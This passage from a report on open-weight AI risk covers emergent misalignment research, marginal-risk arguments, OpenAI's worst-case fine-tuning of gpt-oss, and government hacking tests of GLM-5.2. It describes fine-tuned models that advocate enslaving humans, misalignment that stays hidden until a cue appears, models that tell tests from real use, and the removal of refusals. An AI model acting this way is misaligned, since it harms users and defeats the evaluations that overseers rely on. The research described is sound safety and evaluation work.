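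The search methods add to the bias. Google discovered PROMPTFLUX by searching files on a malware-scanning site for programs that contacted Gemini. SentinelLabs searched programs for prompts and for keys in the formats that commercial AI providers use. Both methods work well on malware that calls a hosted service, but they miss ordinary malware that an attacker had a private model write beforehand, because the finished program contains neither a key nor a prompt. LAMEHUG is known to have used an open model partly because its developers did not run the model themselves.

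Published cases of misuse are also selected. Guru and colleagues chose 832 accounts from a larger number because they had enough detail on those, and Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". A company may publish such cases to warn others or to show that its monitoring works, while another company with just as much misuse may publish nothing. Criminals' interest in newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 is worth watching, but it doesn't show how many attacks involve them either.

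Even a complete count would not show what the attackers would have done otherwise. LAMEHUG's developers could have used a script, and a group banned from Claude may be able to continue with another model. A release's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what other tools already allow, depends on these alternatives.

### Training a model on insecure code

Meanwhile, safety researchers were using Qwen2.5-Coder to study how a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The code had no comments pointing out the flaws, and the examples stated no harmful intent. For comparison, they trained other copies on secure code.

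Betley and colleagues then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to programming. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Some of the models trained on insecure code wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice on everyday matters. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because narrow training on insecure code had led to broadly bad behaviour.

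The effect was much stronger in GPT-4o than in the open model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that in the original experiment roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 4.3% to 10.1%. Under a stricter count that excluded answers given as code, 16 of 400 answers were misaligned, compared with none of 400 after training on secure code, so the effect in Qwen is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

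*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the answers, because they were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein also wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions of that sentence, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code and threatened the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

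The effect replicated in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. Models also tended to learn to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This is reassuring for a company that fine-tunes a model in good faith and checks it during training, but it offers no protection against someone who wants a misaligned model.

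### Looking for the cause inside the models

At each step of processing a text, a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in them, a pattern of increases and decreases that goes with some trait, and test it by steering:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α sets how strongly v is applied. If adding v makes a normal model misaligned and subtracting it makes a misaligned model behave normally, the direction helps cause the misalignment.

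OpenAI could do this with GPT-4o because it had the weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. After further fine-tuning on 200 benign examples, their tests no longer detected the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

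Outsiders could not repeat that work on GPT-4o, but they could try the method on open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of their answers were misaligned. Features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to remove a model's restrictions grew stronger, while those linked to refusal grew weaker. Steering a single feature in the largest Gemma model produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the fine-tuning had. Steering features picked at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect.

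Drake and Eberstadt moved a direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model to another that shared only its initial training. This made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The result supports a shared cause with a modest effect. In a model trained on openly harmful advice, removing the direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

The fine-tuning method also mattered. Training on insecure code with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when all the weights were updated. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA relies on the persona as a shortcut because its capacity is limited, and that updating all the weights makes the shortcut unnecessary. However, they tested this mainly on Qwen2.5, and training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment even when they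 updated every weight.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They studied six open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and measured how far each test prompt lay from the average of the training prompts in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

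Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on format are harder to reconcile with a single persona. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Directions from models trained on two kinds of bad advice were similar, but those from models trained on insecure code and on medical advice were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made its misalignment worse. A direction can therefore strongly influence one model without being the common cause of misalignment in all of them. Their own description, a partly shared set of directions, fits this evidence better than a universal evil persona does.

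This work makes simple repairs look less safe. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while training all its weights on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies, including later training on harmless conversations, can leave misalignment hidden until a prompt contains the right cue, such as a format that resembles code. Wang and colleagues' 200 benign examples may therefore have removed less misalignment than their tests suggested.

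The models' training data is secret, so Vetter and colleagues had to search for the origin of these features in a million web documents from an open collection. The documents that activated the features most were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same material did. Stories about villains in the original training data may have produced the features, but nobody can check this without access to that data.

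Ordinary chat questions are a weak test of an open-weight model fine-tuned on code, because the worst behaviour may appear only when the prompt looks like the training data. This lesson applies however the dispute over personas is resolved.

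## gpt-oss and the marginal-risk test for releasing weights

The insecure-code experiments show how much other people can change a model once they have its weights. OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous such changes could be before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It trained the larger model on harmful tasks and compared the results with models people could already use. This comparison measures marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists, and it can justify releasing a model that adds little. But many releases that each add little risk can together add a lot.

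### The general case for open release

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company that downloads the weights avoids that cost and can compete with the developer's own products. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, expect open weights to increase competition among applications, but not among the few companies that supply the chips. They also say open developers are at a disadvantage because they miss the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models.

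Keeping data on one's own machines matters particularly in healthcare and finance. Other users can adapt a downloaded model to languages and professions that large companies neglect, or run it where internet access is unreliable. Open weights also give more people a say in what a model will do. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who were simulating human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed that speech.

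Outsiders can also look for flaws that the developer missed, though they may not find any. The research on personas inside Qwen, Llama and Gemma models needed the weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such research reduces the risk of people losing control of AI, and that open models also help by making the public more aware of what AI can do. The post concedes that open models may also help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which could increase that risk.

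### The general case against it

Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back, see how people use them or stop people from removing the model's refusals. An attacker does not need the skill to remove them, because one capable team can publish an altered copy for anyone to download and run, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

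Harm can also be accidental. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals, and a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the products built on it. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger and colleagues, describes how people could misuse open models for disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also considers other ways to pursue the goals of open source, such as releasing a model to progressively larger groups or giving full access only to auditors and vetted researchers. Either approach would keep much of the outside scrutiny, but a small company or hospital without access would not benefit.

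Supporters of open release reply that society can also stop an attack at points other than the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to platforms that moderate content, security companies that fix flaws, and suppliers that control dangerous materials. The strength of this reply depends on the threat, because some of these defences work much better than others.

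### Comparing a release with what already exists

The general arguments are too broad to settle whether a developer should release a particular model. Marginal risk narrows the question to a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

If a web search already returns a clear explanation of a hacking method, an open model adds almost no risk by explaining it too. A model's marginal risk therefore depends heavily on what the developer compares it with.

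| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and older software | What the model adds to tools people had before | Finding information is not the same as being able to use it |
| A closed model | What the loss of the developer's control adds | The closed model's safeguards may fail too |
| Weights already released | What one more download adds | The baseline rises as developers release better models |

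Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps and apply them to one cyber threat, the use of AI to find software flaws automatically. They start by naming the threat and the people behind it, who could be lone hackers, small groups or states. Next they describe the risk without open models. Attackers already have programs that find flaws, including fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Attackers also need to find only one useful flaw, while defenders must protect against all of them.

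The third step covers existing defences. Companies run the same kinds of search on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything. In the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues looked for evidence that open models increased the risk. In early 2024 they knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for flaws with an open model. A closed model would be easier to monitor, but its developer would struggle to tell an attacker looking for flaws from a programmer who wants to fix them.

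The fifth step is to assess how easily defences could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to make a popular fuzzer test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The sixth step is to state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Under these assumptions, they judged the marginal risk low.

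Those assumptions have become harder to rely on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Defenders also hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into their most important systems. Anthropic has since withheld its Mythos model from public release because of its cyber abilities. Google's Big Sleep agent, however, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025. The 2024 verdict was reasonable for the models of that time, but a developer releasing a much stronger model would have to repeat the analysis.

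The test does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. Using these models takes little skill or computing power, and nobody can withdraw them. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

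Earlier studies of misuse had rarely measured marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks, which gave no evidence of marginal risk. Such a gap leaves the size of the risk unknown and doesn't show that it was low.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two reasoning models that are good at coding. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and uses 5 billion of them for each token. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about 4 bits each, so the model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At its highest reasoning setting, it solved 62.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Both models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence with a separate usage policy, the combination that Chae and colleagues consider legally weak. Unlike o1, the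 models show their full reasoning, which OpenAI did not train to look acceptable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, sets a High level of ability. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The unaltered gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any category. OpenAI then investigated whether attackers could train the model to reach High in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

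In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own best training methods. They made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused a request, and others that they also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

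They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model below High in both areas. They also tested three open-weight models on biology: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
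| Specialist practical knowledge in biology | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long written answers on biological risk | Lower | No clear difference |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points above R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking contests | 3 points lower | Not compared |
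| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The extra training substantially improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The altered model did well on written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Training for hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. Web access rarely helped. Other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points.

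Giving the model repeated tries was more promising. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional contest problems if given 367 tries at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many tries, but one trying to stay hidden on someone else's network probably could not.

### The reasoning behind the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered versions had not reached High. Another open-weight model also scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but judged the marginal risk small.

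The comparison with other open-weight models erred on the side of caution, because OpenAI gave only gpt-oss further training. Attackers could also train Kimi K2 or R1 further, so those models' scores understate what people could already get from them. For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model. This gave OpenAI evidence that gpt-oss was below the company's limit for hacking, but it published no measurement of how much hacking ability gpt-oss added beyond existing open-weight models.

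The biology argument also relied heavily on a few tests. The evaluation group METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which uses published laboratory procedures. At the reviewers' urging, OpenAI checked ProtocolQA more carefully. It also added the test with unpublished procedures, which experts wrote for the purpose, and o3 scored below the expert level there too. The reviewers also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal the other tests did not.

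On the test of specialist practical knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for individual experts, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table lists eight, including five of the six most urgent. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes OpenAI for making the decision without external oversight. The criticism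 is accurate about the decision, though outsiders improved the tests behind it. The article adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests.

### When the baseline keeps rising

New open-weight releases raised the baseline while OpenAI was testing, which lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making the model itself safer. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio's tests put the altered gpt-oss 3 to 5 points ahead. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to its own biology tests and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

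Suppose developers release any model that scores at most 5 points higher on dangerous ability than the best existing open-weight model, and each new model scores 3 points higher. Every release passes, and after ten releases open-weight models have gained 30 points, an increase the test would have rejected in a single release. If the developers had instead set a limit of 20 points above the starting level, the seventh release, at 21, would have failed.

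Equal gains in ability can also add increasing amounts of harm. If an attack has five stages that must all work, a model that succeeds at each stage 60% of the time completes the attack 8% of the time. If ten successive releases each raise the rate per stage by 3 percentage points, the first (from 60% to 63%) adds about 2 points to the completion rate, while the tenth (from 87% to 90%) adds 9, bringing it to 59%. A developer that assumed the tenth release would add only as much harm as the first would badly underestimate it.

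Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High or beyond without any one release making a clear jump. They advise developers to consider total as well as marginal risk.

Some companies' safety policies refer to risk relative to competitors' models, a baseline that changes with each release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found explicit or implicit references to this comparison in at least six of thirteen published policies. OpenAI added it in April 2025, four months before gpt-oss. Its policy allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to do this only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, to stay more protective than the other developer, and to acknowledge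 the change publicly.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make this judgement well. A company may overestimate a rival's model or fail to notice its safeguards, and then relax its own unnecessarily. One careless release could also lead several companies to relax their safeguards at once. They observe that a regulator would hardly let an airline cut safety measures just because a competitor had caused more deaths.

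*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the moral objection using the example of two laboratories, each careless enough to have a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. The second laboratory's carelessness does not excuse the first. Having two such laboratories instead of one also raises the chance of a pandemic within a year from about 11% to about 21%.

The laboratory analogy fits some AI risks better than others. Each laboratory can start a pandemic by itself, so the total risk is nearly the sum of the individual risks. An attacker who already has a suitable open-weight model, however, gains little from a second one with the same abilities. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of users, so another popular model with weak safeguards can add to it even if the model is no more capable. Williams and colleagues also note that an attacker may get more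 from two models with different strengths than from either alone. A developer therefore cannot call its release harmless just because a similar model exists.

### Limits, fixed baselines and defenders

One proposed answer is to limit total danger regardless of what other developers have released, which is roughly how OpenAI's High level works. Tse and colleagues propose "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and would stop the release of any model that crosses one. They would also set a lower limit on ability for open-weight models. If a closed service blocks nine out of ten misuse attempts and an altered open model blocks none, then with equal ability and equal numbers of attempts, ten times as many get through on the open model.

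Tse and colleagues let the limit depend on how well society can absorb the harm, so it can rise as defences improve. That is sensible, but a developer under commercial pressure could use it to argue for a higher limit. Any limit is also only as useful as the tests for whether a model has reached it. Total risk is harder to estimate than the difference in risk between two models, because the worst outcomes are rare and we have little experience of them.

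Developers could also use a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently state which baseline they use, and recommends that they do. In the example of ten releases, the fixed baseline would show the full 30 points.

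A fixed baseline does not show whether withholding a model would reduce risk. If open-weight models already stand 30 points above the baseline, withholding one more model of the same ability does not lower the total. Developers need a fixed baseline to measure how much risk has built up and a moving one to measure what withholding their own model would change. When the total risk is too high but the marginal risk is close to zero, the remedy has to come from elsewhere, such as better defences or an agreement among developers about the next release. The paper on baselines urges developers to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

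The third proposal is to count how a release benefits defenders. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their six steps include no way to weigh benefits against risks, or to account for the downsides of not releasing a model. A developer that measures only harm will find some in almost any capable model, and its results will omit the benefit to security teams that could have used the model to find flaws before attackers did. Tse and colleagues include such benefits, but only if defenders adapt faster than attackers gain from the same weights.

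That condition is easier to meet in some fields than in others. A programmer can use a model to find a flaw and fix it the same day, although many organisations install fixes slowly. In biology, Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Benefits to defenders are therefore a better argument for releasing a model that finds software flaws well than for releasing one that could help make a pathogen. The same model may do both, so a developer cannot simply offset the dangers in one field with the benefits in another.

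### How far a developer's own test can reach

OpenAI had good reasons to think its test was demanding. Few attackers have OpenAI's training methods, and gpt-oss had already been trained so much that a little more training was unlikely to change it much. The results are strong evidence about the risk from attackers like the one OpenAI described, using the methods of August 2025.

They provide less evidence about attackers with more resources. METR notes that OpenAI left out the case of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, perhaps without intending any harm. Zhang recommends that developers specify the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time before testing, so that readers can see which threats a result covers. OpenAI did describe its attacker, and METR had pressed it to make the description clear.

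Wallace and colleagues also list ways they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple software around the model, although other researchers had obtained better results by dividing an attack among several agents. They did not combine gpt-oss with other models, or test whether an attacker could teach it the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of its training data.

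Better tools can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. Later in 2025, Samadi and colleagues used their method of choosing among gpt-oss-120b's programs to reach a gold-level Informatics Olympiad score. Wallace and colleagues had let the model choose among its own hacking attempts and found only a small gain. Choosing is easier in programming contests, because running a program gives quick evidence of whether it works. Still, the Olympiad result is a reason not to treat a model's score at release as its ceiling, particularly for tasks where an attacker can check each attempt in private.

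The difficulty extends beyond OpenAI. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but not prove that a model is safe. That month Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss abilities that would appear in real use.

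A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin between the worst result it measures and the limit it has set. It has to guess how large the margin should be, because that depends on future methods. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much margin it left. Releasing in stages gives outsiders time to find what the developer missed. Z.ai later did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model before it published the weights. Tse and colleagues also recommend testing again whenever the training methods or tools change materially. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can use a worrying new result only to warn defenders and inform its decision about the next model.

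## GLM-5.2 as measured by the US and British governments

OpenAI tested gpt-oss itself and kept its thresholds private, so readers had to take part of the result on trust. The testing of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was more independent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested the model and published their findings in July. They wanted to know how far it trailed the best closed models, particularly at hacking.

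Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. GLM-5.2 is a model for coding and long agent tasks, built on the company's earlier GLM-5. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai reduced the processing the model needs, which made longer inputs practical. Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence but did not disclose the training data or the methods specific to this version.

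Silicon Valley praised the launch, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agent abilities. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at similar token usage. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

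### Running the model on government servers

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. It used a copy quantized to 8 bits per weight, half the original size, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. Mistakes in the set-up can lower a model's scores unnoticed, so CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a school mathematics contest), and reproduced Z.ai's scores.

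Open weights let CAISI make this check without Z.ai's help. It could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through a hosted service, and it needed special versions without the usual filters to measure their full ability. Other laboratories could not repeat those tests without the developers' cooperation.

Neither test involves programming, so the matching scores confirm that CAISI was running the model properly but do not test Z.ai's claim about coding. On its other mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the answer format, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

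### A public coding test and a private one

CAISI tested coding with SWE-bench Verified, whose bug-fixing tasks are public, and PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests check the new version. Both scores are percentages of tests passed.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
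|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

On the public test, GLM-5.2 was about 12 points behind Opus 4.8 and 6 behind GPT-5.5. On the private test, it was 19 points behind Opus 4.8 and 36 behind GPT-5.5. CAISI also found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had compared it with.

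Contamination would produce this pattern, because GLM-5.2 could have memorised SWE-bench's published fixes but not PortBench's answers. Training a model on many similar tasks, even without the benchmark's answers, can have a similar effect by making it better at that format than at programming in general. OpenCoder's high score on HumanEval and low score on LiveCodeBench raised the same suspicion.

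But percentage points are a poor way to compare gaps when one test is much easier than the other, because a model near the top has few points left to gain. Odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, adjust for this. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8's odds are 87.1/12.9, or 6.8, and GLM-5.2's are 75.3/24.7, or 3.0, so Opus 4.8 leads by a factor of 2.2. On PortBench, the odds are 60.7/39.3 and 41.7/58.3, again a factor of about 2.2. By this rough measure, GLM-5.2 was no further behind Opus 4.8 on the private test than on the public one. GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2, however, grows from a factor of 1.4 on the public test to 5.0 on the private one.

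Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also swap order between the tests. Opus 4.8 scored higher at repairing bugs but 17 points lower at rewriting tools, so the two tests may measure different skills. Contamination could also have raised Opus 4.8's public score, since OpenAI's audit found signs of it in an Anthropic model too. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A cleaner comparison would use the same kind of task in both tests, for example by adding a private set of new SWE-bench-style bug repairs.

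The limits on each attempt may also have mattered. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and budget, which for PortBench was one million weighted tokens. A model that needs longer reasoning to reach the same answer uses up its budget sooner. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. That difference makes contamination or tuning to public tests a more plausible general explanation, though the private benchmarks may also contain different kinds of task.

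### Putting many tests on one scale

To compare models across tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and draws its charts on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9 and solves it 53% of the time.

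The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, so the better of two models should be more likely to succeed at every task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 do not fit this assumption on the two coding tests. A contaminated test also raises a model's estimated ability, because the calculation treats memorised answers the same as other correct answers. CAISI reduces the first problem by calculating hacking ability separately from overall ability. On the hacking scale, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

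One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements, ranging from crashing V8 to making it run any code the attacker wants. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

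The companies Graphistry and Semgrep were more impressed and rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. This does not contradict CAISI, because finding a flaw is a different task from building a working attack from it. In the security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one suite.

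### Britain's tests of hacking

AISI tested models on both short tasks and long simulated attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, taking apart a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 need roughly one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

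GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hacking models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. When AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, both models matched the same counterparts.

The long test, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker already has access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

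AISI cannot tell whether the model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. From both kinds of test, it estimated a lag of four to seven months.

For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The lag therefore seems to have narrowed, but the two ranges overlap slightly, and the earlier figures come from internal tests that AISI had not published.

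AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. However, the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so reaching step 11 there does not mean that GLM-5.2 could get as far inside a well-defended company.

### What an attack costs

At the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI also compared costs between pairs of models on short tasks that both models solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

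These savings apply to work that the cheaper model can already do reliably. A low price per token doesn't help with a step the model never completes, but it lets an attacker make more attempts at a step it sometimes completes. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved its shared tasks at about a forty-fifth of the cost of Opus 4.5, so an attacker could afford many failures. The cost of running either open-weight model also depends on the hardware or host, and AISI did not use the developers' own services for its tests.

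### What GLM-5.2 refused to do

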